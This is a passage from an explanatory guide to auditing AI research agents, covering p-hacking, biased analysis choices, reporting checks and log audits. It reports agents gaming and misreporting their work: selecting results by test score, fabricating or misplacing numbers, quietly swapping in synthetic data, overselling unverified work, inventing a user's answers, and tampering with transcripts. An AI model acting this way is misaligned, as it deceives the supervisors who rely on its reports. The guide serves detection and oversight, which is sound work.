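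The 200 trials come from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, but a rise from 0% to 49% is far too large for that to explain. A test score that has influenced the choice no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. The systems' choices may still be defensible, because a test score far below the validation score is a reason to suspect overfitting.

Agent Laboratory may have shifted less because it rates each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist-v2 compares all five at once, with their test scores side by side. Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In another experiment, they found no sign that either system trained on test data, so a supervisor who checked only the training code would have found nothing wrong. The fix is to remove test scores from everything the selection step can read and compute them after the choice. The same fix applies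 to newer models, because the flaw is in the information the system passes to the model.

### Many defensible analyses of the same data

Many research questions have no leaderboard, and the result is an estimate of an effect with a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. With that threshold, a single test planned in advance gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

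Suppose the plant-disease laboratory tests whether its app helps by giving it to half of 400 farms, chosen at random. The analyst can measure yield, spending on fungicide or profit, include or exclude farms hit by hail, and adjust for farm size or not. The analyst can also use data from the whole season, the first half or the second half. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 defensible analyses. If the app had no effect and the 36 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

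Running analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking. But an analyst can have the same problem after running only one test. For example, an analyst might look at the data, notice that the farms with hail look odd, drop them and test the rest. With different data, the analyst would have made another choice that seemed just as reasonable. Gelman and Loken named this problem the "garden of forking paths" in 2013 and pointed out that it can arise even when the analyst isn't fishing for results.

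Agents make it easy to run another experiment or analysis, so analysts' time no longer limits the search for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes this in A/B testing, where a company compares two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. It reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days.

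Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. These rates are close to a worst case, because the request invites a search and lets the agent choose both the hypothesis and the analysis. However, many people would make a similar request without meaning to encourage p-hacking.

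### Whether a stated belief changes the estimate

Two studies from 2026 tested whether an agent's conclusions depend on what it has been told to believe. Both used the same survey data and the same question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Dozens of human teams had already analysed these data and reached conflicting answers.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave 20 agents a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration belief and another 20 a paragraph stating the opposite belief. They told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 as its headline result.

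Agents with opposite beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' gap in statistical significance was about nine times the human one. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real link, a gap of 0.008 remained, about 40% of the original.

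Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could trace where the gap between the two groups came from. In the first round, the groups got nearly identical results. The gap grew as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they picked a headline result. In one case, two agents with opposite beliefs found almost the same negative association and responded in different ways, either of which would look reasonable in a paper. The anti-immigration agent treated the association as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and controlled for them.

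Reviewing the reports didn't solve the problem. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses (86%), and all the gaps above come from analyses that passed. In a sample of 40 analyses, at least two of three human reviewers passed 31. The reviewers worked from structured summaries, and the human reviewers agreed only modestly with one another, so a pass isn't strong evidence of quality. But agents passed about equally often whichever belief they held, so a reviewer couldn't have used quality to decide between them.

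Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three sets of instructions. When they told the agents to act as a researcher who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the agents changed many of their methods, but the average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be due to chance.

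In the third set of instructions, Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then reached a favourable verdict in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Codex's favourable verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

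Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules, which state in advance what would count as support, for example at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Claude Code wrote a rule in 11 runs under the neutral instructions and in 8 under the confirmatory ones. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because runs with a rule also differed between the two sets of instructions. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. With confirmatory instructions, 18 runs supported it and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule supported it. Since having the agent write a rule is not enough, the supervisor should write it, or at least approve it, and have a program apply it to the estimates.

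The most likely reason beliefs moved the estimates in only one of the two studies is the order of the work. Miao and colleagues' agents saw each result before choosing the next model, and then picked one out of 100. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a research plan before running anything, follow it, and report all their models. The averages in the second study also cover every reported model, so they would hide any selection of a headline result. Averaging can't explain all of the difference, because the average estimates in Miao and colleagues' tenth round had also drifted apart. The studies also used different language models, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with no belief instead of comparing two opposite beliefs. An experiment that varied only whether agents had to follow a plan would show whether the plan made the difference, but neither study included one.

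### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) isolated the effect of timing. The researchers took records from real databases, such as product sales and beer ratings, and randomly labelled the units as treated or untreated without changing anything else, so the true effect was zero. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments.

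The models could choose only what background information to adjust for. Adjusting for a customer's past purchases, for example, removes some of the noise from a comparison of later purchases. Each model had ten rounds to improve its adjustment and saw the estimated effect and p-value after every round. It then had to tell a product team whether the effect was significant.

When the models searched on the complete data, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. He and colleagues then applied a rule they call Lock Before Reveal. The data arrive in ten batches, and the agent has to commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes in it. It can use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches, but it can't change an earlier analysis. The final estimate combines all ten batches. With this rule, the false positive rate fell to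 between 5.4% and 7.9%.

The rule works because the fixed analysis can't depend on luck in the new batch. Whatever the agent has learned or is trying to find, the random assignment in that batch is as likely to push the estimate up as down. The adjustments that agents proposed under the rule were no safer in themselves. When He and colleagues reran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the false positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

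Averaged over the eleven models, the false-positive rate was 11.1% with search on the complete data and 6.8% with the rule. The models' first analyses, chosen before any search, gave 7.5%. He and colleagues say the search roughly doubled the false positives, which is right relative to the nominal 5%, but the increase over these first analyses is about 50%. They don't explain why the rate exceeded 5% even without search. In a larger check with 2,000 new random assignments, the rule's intervals missed the true effect about 5% of the time, as they should, so the excess may be due to chance or something particular to the four tasks in the main experiment.

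These rates are much lower than the 54% to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues found, probably because the models could change only the adjustment, not the outcome, subgroup or question. A supervisor who sets the question and outcome in advance prevents most of the damage.

Releasing data in batches also wastes less of it than the usual safe method of searching on one part and estimating on the rest. He and colleagues compared the two in experiments with a known effect. Setting aside three of the ten batches for the search made the confidence intervals 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment, because losing those data widened the intervals more than the adjustment narrowed them. Lock Before Reveal made the intervals 13% to 17% narrower than with no adjustment. Getting the same improvement without adjustment would take about a third to nearly a half more data. The guarantee holds only for randomised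 experiments with known assignment probabilities. A supervisor who already has all the data can still release them in stages, as He and colleagues did, provided that the agent can't open the later batches.

### Pre-registration when the data already exist

Lock Before Reveal is in effect a series of small pre-registrations, whereas ordinary pre-registration files one plan for the whole study. Ordinary pre-registration prevents p-hacking only if nobody has seen the results when the plan is filed, which is hard to guarantee with an agent. Given a public dataset, an agent can try 100 analyses in an afternoon and then register the one with the best result as its plan.

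*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking in studies where a language model labels the data. Researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis, then must use the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't tune the prompts to that model beforehand.

They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with known answers. The first task was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and they assumed that none were. The second was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day should have fewer half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if it produced an error of at least 3 percentage points in the desired direction. In the first task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on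 one model (73.9%) failed on the next model. In the second, 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed. In a test that Thomas and colleagues had pre-registered, 6 of 7 failed. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

Most of the hacks in the calorie task look like luck. Of the 184 usable model-combination pairs, 44 (24%) crossed the threshold. A combination that had just crossed it did so again on the next model 27% of the time, so crossing it once barely predicted crossing it again. This supports retesting, but about a quarter of the hacks would still have passed a retest. This is partly because the threshold was low. It required the later day to win 53% of the time, whereas a conventional test with only 100 diaries would require 59%.

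In most projects, a supervisor can get the same protection without waiting for a new model by withholding the outcome data from the agent until it has filed its plan. The plan should name the main outcome, the exclusions, the statistical test and the decision rule. This makes the analysis less flexible, and the agent may find something important that the plan didn't cover. It can still report this, labelled as exploratory, and the supervisor can have it tested on new data. The company behind *Learnings and Pitfalls* now audits finished sessions with this distinction in mind, looking for searches across metrics or time windows, and for exclusions added or experiments extended after someone had seen the results.

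### What the other remedies cost

For an outcome-gradable task, a final test used once is usually the best remedy, and its main drawback is the amount of data it needs. If the wheat classifier gets about 80% of 500 new farm photographs right, the standard error is 1.8 points, which is too large to confirm a 1-point gain. Halving the standard error takes 2,000 photographs. The supervisor should run this test personally, so that the agent can't use a disappointing result to improve the method.

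Counting all the tries takes almost no effort if the evaluator keeps the count, which has to include abandoned methods, repeated submissions of the same model and extra random seeds. The count alone doesn't correct a result, but the supervisor can use it with the table above to estimate how much the result is inflated. Selective reporting is very hard to detect without a record of the tries. When Luo and colleagues gave an automated auditor only the finished papers, it flagged 32% of those with selective reporting and 25% of those without it. When the auditor also had the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%, respectively.

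A correction for multiple tests raises the standard of evidence to allow for the number of tries. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 150 tests a result needs a p-value below about 0.0003. To have the same chance of detecting a real effect, the study needs about 2.5 times as much data. The correction also leaves the selected result's estimated effect as inflated as before. It is most useful when fresh data is unavailable.

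Correcting for multiple tests depends on a full count of the outcomes the agent examined. An agent might look at graphs of 20 outcomes, test the three that look promising and correct for only three. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often made such corrections without being asked, but that the p-values were still invalid because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

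Their alternative takes advantage of the fact that, unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. They rerun the agent with the same instructions on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then compare subsamples where that analysis looks favourable, meaning that its p-value is at least as low as the one reported, with all subsamples:

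λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when it looks favourable) ÷ (how often it chooses it overall)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the selection. If the agent chooses the analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples but on only 20% of all subsamples, λ is 3 and a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06. If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the data showed, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved this way on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, but GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable.

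In simulations this brought false positives down to nearly 5%. The method requires many runs, which is practical for a 15-minute data analysis but not for a two-day training project. It also assumes that the instructions didn't depend on the data. If the supervisor rewrote the prompt after seeing a dull first result, rerunning the agent won't reveal that part of the selection.

When the data are old and everyone has seen them, the most informative remedy is often to report the spread of results across reasonable analyses. Miao and colleagues had agents with different beliefs, and some with none, generate thousands of analyses of the immigration question, and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty than the limited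 sample did, and a paper with one analysis would have shown readers only the uncertainty from the sample.

They also propose an "m-value" for a reported result, which is roughly the share of reasonable analyses that give a result at least as extreme. Of the human teams' published analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked reasonable analyses at random. The agent runs cost about $100 in total. But the m-value depends on which agents, beliefs and prompts generated the comparison set, and an unusual analysis may be the only correct one. A low value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that analysis, but it doesn't prove p-hacking.

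A supervisor can also test how an agent behaves when the data contain nothing to discover. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent answered 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled to destroy any relationship between them. The researchers also made small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming columns or adding a sentence that suggested a conclusion.

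For five datasets, the agent consistently answered yes on the real data and gave clearly different answers on the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes was poorly supported for the other six. This is less of a concern for five of them, because the agent's average answer was already no. For the sixth, the average was a weak yes (55.8), but the answers varied widely and overlapped too much with those from shuffled data, so a single run could have produced a confident and unfounded yes. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its answers were.

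Far fewer than 200 runs per question are often enough to reveal a serious problem. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 20 runs on shuffled data would cost about $34. If an agent with the supervisor's exact instructions reports a discovery in 10 of the 20, its discovery in the real data is very weak evidence. If it reports none, selection is less of a concern, but the data themselves may still contain errors. Shuffling the labels of the wheat photographs would break the link between rust and the blue tray along with every other link, so the agent would pass this check and still be wrong about the farms.

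## Comparing the written report with what was done

An agent can run a sound experiment and still describe it wrongly. It may report a number that no experiment produced, depart from the plan without saying so, leave out failures, or draw a conclusion stronger than the data support. A supervisor who has only the report can often spot an overstated conclusion but will usually miss the other three faults.

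| Fault | Example from the wheat project | What the report alone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | The agent reports 84% accuracy on farm photographs that it never scored | Usually nothing, unless the number is impossible or conflicts with another |
| Undisclosed departure | The plan promised five seeds per variant, and the agent ran three | Nothing, if the report describes the plan instead of the run |
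| Omitted failure | The program skipped 150 photographs that it could not load | Sometimes a gap, such as 1,850 test results where there should be 2,000 |
| Overstated conclusion | The agent writes that the app works on farms after testing it only on laboratory photographs | Often the whole fault, if the report describes the data honestly |

Reviewers can catch a few invented numbers with simple arithmetic. An accuracy of 84.3% on 50 photographs can't be right, because 42 correct answers give 84% and 43 give 86%. This check doesn't catch numbers that were invented carefully. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) describes a study called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers without running any experiments. The AI reviewing systems in that study accepted up to 82% of the papers.

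### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Early evaluations suggested that research agents often made up results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, had fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its creators inspected. In an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. Both figures include results that were wrong but not made up.

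Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate the two using *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Most of its objections concerned mismatches between the paper and the work. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of the checks on tracing numbers, and only 1% of the checks for hard-coded results. However, the pass rate depends heavily on the judge. On a sample of 30 submissions, the first judge passed 6 and a second judge passed 12.

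The researchers then took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and searched by hand for the source of each one. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right source, 47 matched a value in the agent's files that belonged to something else, and 6 matched nothing relevant. One paper reported the baseline's score as the new method's. Another gave a single seed's result as the average of three seeds.

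Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that unsupported numbers are mostly genuine values reported in the wrong place. Their examples are convincing, but their count of 47 such numbers against 6 others is weaker evidence. When they changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, nearly nine in ten still matched some value in the files, and 72% did when the bulk data was excluded. Many invented numbers would therefore also look misplaced. In one case, a reported cost multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

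A supervisor checking a reported number has to confirm which run, metric and method it belongs to. The obvious test, searching the files for the number, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in this study.

### Undisclosed departures and a ceiling on honest scores

Some departures from the plan are small. *Into the Unknown* describes one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Neither error necessarily changes the conclusion, but someone reading only the paper can't tell how large a departure is.

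Luo and colleagues found larger ones with a test that other people can reuse. They gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 the task of classifying rows of coloured shapes, with 10,000 rows for testing. Without telling the systems, they picked 20% or 30% of the labels at random and reversed them, either in the validation and test data only or in the training data as well. Nothing in a row indicates whether its label is one of the reversed ones, so an honest method can't predict the reversals. Its expected score is:

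expected accuracy = a × (1 − q) + (1 − a) × q

Here a is the method's accuracy on the true labels, and q is the share of reversed labels. The second term appears because a wrong answer counts as right when the label is also wrong. If q is 20%, a method that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and a perfect method scores 80%. With 10,000 test rows, luck moves the score by only about 0.4 points, so a score well above 80% means something other than skill produced it.

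The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, two with a ceiling of 80% and one with a ceiling of 70%. A fourth run reported 97.5% with a ceiling of 70%. Luo and colleagues designed the test to catch training on the test data, which neither system did. But the systems sometimes used only part of the data or generated new data, and their papers did not always disclose this. Newly generated rows would have no reversed labels, which would explain the perfect scores.

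The test missed some of these changes. In one run, Agent Laboratory replaced the data with synthetic examples to work faster, according to its logs, and reported 66%, below the ceiling of 70%. Another run used a subset of the data and reported 71%, too close to the ceiling to be conclusive. Luo and colleagues found altered data in seven runs, but only four of them scored far above the ceiling. A score below the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the right data.

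In the wheat project, the supervisor could reverse the labels of 20% of the leaves in a trial run and keep the true labels private. With 2,000 test photographs, a score above about 82% would need an explanation. The test would be more useful if the supervisor reversed the labels of all five pictures of a leaf together, before the agent split the data. If the agent then put pictures of the same leaf in both the training and the test data, a classifier that memorised leaves would reproduce the reversed labels and could score above that level.

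The old classifier, which is right 86% of the time, would score about 72% on these labels, so an agent could inflate its score by 8 points without reaching the ceiling. A score above the ceiling doesn't prove bad intent. The agent might have noticed the wrong labels and corrected them, which would be good work if the report mentioned it.

### Failures that agents leave out

Reports of success are easier to study in ordinary programming, where people have collected thousands of sessions with coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, counts cases of "overselling", where an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence shows. A case counts only if the accurate picture was available to the agent. In one session, an agent listed a new menu link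 under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

An AI judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions. In one severe case, a faulty tool returned empty answers to 16 questions the agent had asked its user. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions.

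The cause of the sixfold gap between the collections is unclear because the users, tasks and models all differed. The rates also don't measure how many final reports were misleading. The judge counted a false claim even if the agent corrected it a few messages later, which raises the rates. But Transluce found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the judge has to search the whole session for something the agent should have mentioned, so the rates may leave out many failures that the agent didn't report.

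A supervisor can make omissions easier to find by requiring every report to list what failed, what was missing and what the agent used instead, then comparing that list with the error messages in the log. The supervisor also has reason to investigate if the list is empty after a two-day run.

### A society of 936 agents

The broadest comparison so far of agents' reports with their records is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies involved training or examining language models small enough for others to rerun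 the experiments.

The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is strong evidence that the original agents copied and calculated those results correctly, but not that the experiments were sound.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected themselves before publication, making 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. That laboratory gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, which may have made it easier to admit a mistake. Across all the laboratories, only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so most agents weren't hiding disappointing results.

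Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented a non-significant difference as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a trial of a wheat app on 400 farms finds a 3% higher yield, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 8%. The result is not significant, but the interval includes gains that farmers would want. To conclude that the app makes no useful difference, a supervisor has to decide in advance what gain would be useful, say 2%, and the whole interval has to lie below that. A reader can catch this error from the report alone if it gives the interval.

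Another kind of misreading can't be detected from the report alone. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A hosted model returns these errors when it receives too many requests, and if the scoring program counts them as wrong answers, performance appears to fall sharply. The graph accurately plots the recorded scores, and the agent may sincerely believe that the collapse is real. To find the fault, someone has to read the raw outputs at the point where the curve drops, or count the errors and empty answers in each condition.

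### Reviewers who read and reviewers who run the code

The agents' journal shows how little a reviewer can learn from the text alone. Its referees read only the manuscripts, and the agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these openly disclosed the limitation.

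Reading the code worked better. When an outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and paper in all three. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning led another agent to check its own paper. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significant.

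A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Text-only reviews, which cost less than four cents each in this journal, are therefore useful for raising suspicions, but someone has to test each suspicion before acting on it. Rejecting every paper with a major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and testing only the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion.

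This weakness also affects the study's comparison with human research. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matching human preprints from the same months, without being told who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agent papers scored about 2 points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, and 1.3 points higher for the detail needed to repeat the work. The human papers scored 0.4 points higher for novelty and 0.3 for significance. But both models read only the text, so their scores reflect how rigorous the papers looked. The study also found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a simple check with scrambled words.

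The summary of Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) says that the agents "produce rigorous scientific research". This is too general, because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The advantage may be due more to that process than to the agents.

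The evidence on novelty is stronger in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing old skills. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agent studies had not been through any such selection, so the gap probably overstates the difference between typical human and agent work.

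### Following one claim to its output file

A supervisor can check a claim quickly only if the agent kept the right records. Fujimura required the research agent to list the evidence for each claim, mark exploratory claims as such, and supply one command that regenerates every number, table and figure without calling an AI model. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which scripts produce all reported numbers from logged files and an automatic check compares the numbers with the files. The project's checks caught a statistic that included cases it should have excluded, and a draft that an agent had shortened without saying so.

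Suppose the abstract of the wheat report says, "Training on darker copies raised test accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6%, averaged over five seeds." The supervisor can check this claim in five steps.

1. Write down exactly what the claim covers, which here is accuracy on 2,000 test photographs, for the old and new classifiers, averaged over five seeds each. Check that the abstract, the results table and the original plan agree on this.
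2. Ask the agent which file, field and command produced the number, then open the file. The value 88.6 is there, but it belongs to the third seed. The five scores are 86.9, 87.1, 88.6, 87.0 and 86.4, so the average is 87.2%.
3. Count the cases behind each score and look for errors. The new classifier's files contain only 1,850 predictions, because the program failed to load 150 dark photographs and skipped them. The old classifier's files contain all 2,000.
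4. Fix the fault and recompute both scores on the same photographs, using a script that the agent didn't write. If the new classifier gets an average of 90 of the 150 dark photographs right, its accuracy is 85.2%.
5. Compare the run's settings with the plan, then reread the sentence in the abstract. The new classifier is now 0.9 points worse than the old one, so the claimed improvement is gone.

A reviewer who searched the files for "88.6" would have approved this claim at the second step. Recomputing the average would have corrected the number but still left a false gain of 1.1 points. The reviewer would have had to count the photographs to discover that there was no gain.

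Checking a report with hundreds of numbers requires some automation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a reported number with the labels around each matching value in the files. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the claim only if the labels fit well enough and the real number scores higher than all ten. Of 85 claims it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest could also be traced to the files, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the claim by hand, not evidence of an error.

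A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers. On claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. A supervisor could accept the claims that pass both methods and spend the time checking the others.

A supervisor should hand-check a random sample of numbers from the body of the report as well as the headline figures. The judge in *Into the Unknown* examined only two or three points about numbers per submission, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly. Yet the program could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the agent's uncertified numbers could still be traced, but others weren't in any file. If a tenth of a report's numbers are wrong, checking 20 at random gives about an 88% chance of finding at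 least one error.

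## Auditing the logs, the code and the agent's own account

An audit covers the whole run, including attempts left out of the report, while tracing one number to its file settles only one claim. A sensible order is to secure the records, reconstruct the history of attempts, check the code against the claims, question the agent, rerun the results that matter, and then decide. Reruns take the most resources, so the earlier steps should narrow down which results need one.

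A language model usually has to read the logs first, as in the ten-failures study. Before relying on such a model, the supervisor needs to know how many faults it catches and how often it flags sound work.

### What an automated auditor catches

Luo and colleagues measured both rates. For each of four faults, they put together 200 projects from The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, half of which had the fault, and labelled them by hand. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check every project for that fault, once with only the paper and once with the logs and code as well.

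| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

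Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone gave the auditor almost nothing to go on.

Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults, because the two systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own. To plant a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention editing the paper. If they left it unchanged, the paper-only auditor could not have found the leak, and the comparison overstates what the logs add. Accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points for these two faults, but by only 15 and 16.5 points for the other two, and these smaller gains are probably a better guide to ordinary projects.

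### How often an alarm is right

Half the projects in this experiment had the fault. In practice most projects probably won't, and that changes what an alarm means:

share of alarms that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of projects with a fault, d is the share of faults that the auditor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects are faulty. At the overall rates in the table, the auditor flags 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound projects. Only 78 of the 348 flagged projects, or 22%, are faulty, so a supervisor who rejected every flagged project would mostly be rejecting sound ones.

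A second stage therefore has to sort the 348 alarms. It must keep nearly all of the 78 correct ones and dismiss about 97% of the 270 false ones for nine in ten of the remaining alarms to be right. The same model is unlikely to achieve this by rereading the same files, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. The second stage needs a different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code or recomputing the score. An editor in the society of 936 agents did something similar when it tested written criticisms by turning them into scripts. The second stage should also check a random sample of the 652 projects that passed, because 22 of them are faulty. A sample of 50 has a better than 80% chance of including at least one faulty project.

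The auditor looked for only one fault at a time. Testing a project for all four faults takes four checks, each of which could raise a false alarm. If false alarms were independent across the checks, about 77% of entirely sound projects would trigger at least one.

An AI auditor's instructions can greatly change how many defective and correct programs it flags. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra check programs that each carried out one step of a scientific problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones over eight readings. Some of its objections were that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description to focus on the step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. The auditor caught fewer defects, but if one program in ten were defective,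 18% of the programs it flagged would be defective, up from 12%.

A supervisor can estimate the false-alarm rate by auditing work believed to be sound, but has to check each alarm in case the mistake is real. In another of Dong's tests, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 results that were meant to be correct. Eight of these alarms pointed to real mistakes that Dong had made while building the test, and the other four were false.

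### Securing the records and rebuilding the history

The supervisor should copy the records to storage that the agent can't write to, ideally while the run is still going. If an agent can edit its own log, it can make the log useless as evidence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) mentions an investigation that found tampering in some transcripts. Every later step also relies on the records staying informative about what agents do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the UK AI Security Institute, says that many of the properties that keep them informative are weakening.

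*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete log into what the agent received, what it did and what it produced. The first part includes every instruction and limit, which reviewers need to tell a shortcut from a permitted method. The last part includes the grader's input, scoring rules and decision, because the grader can also be wrong. For a research run, the supervisor also needs the code version, settings, random seed and raw outputs of every attempt.

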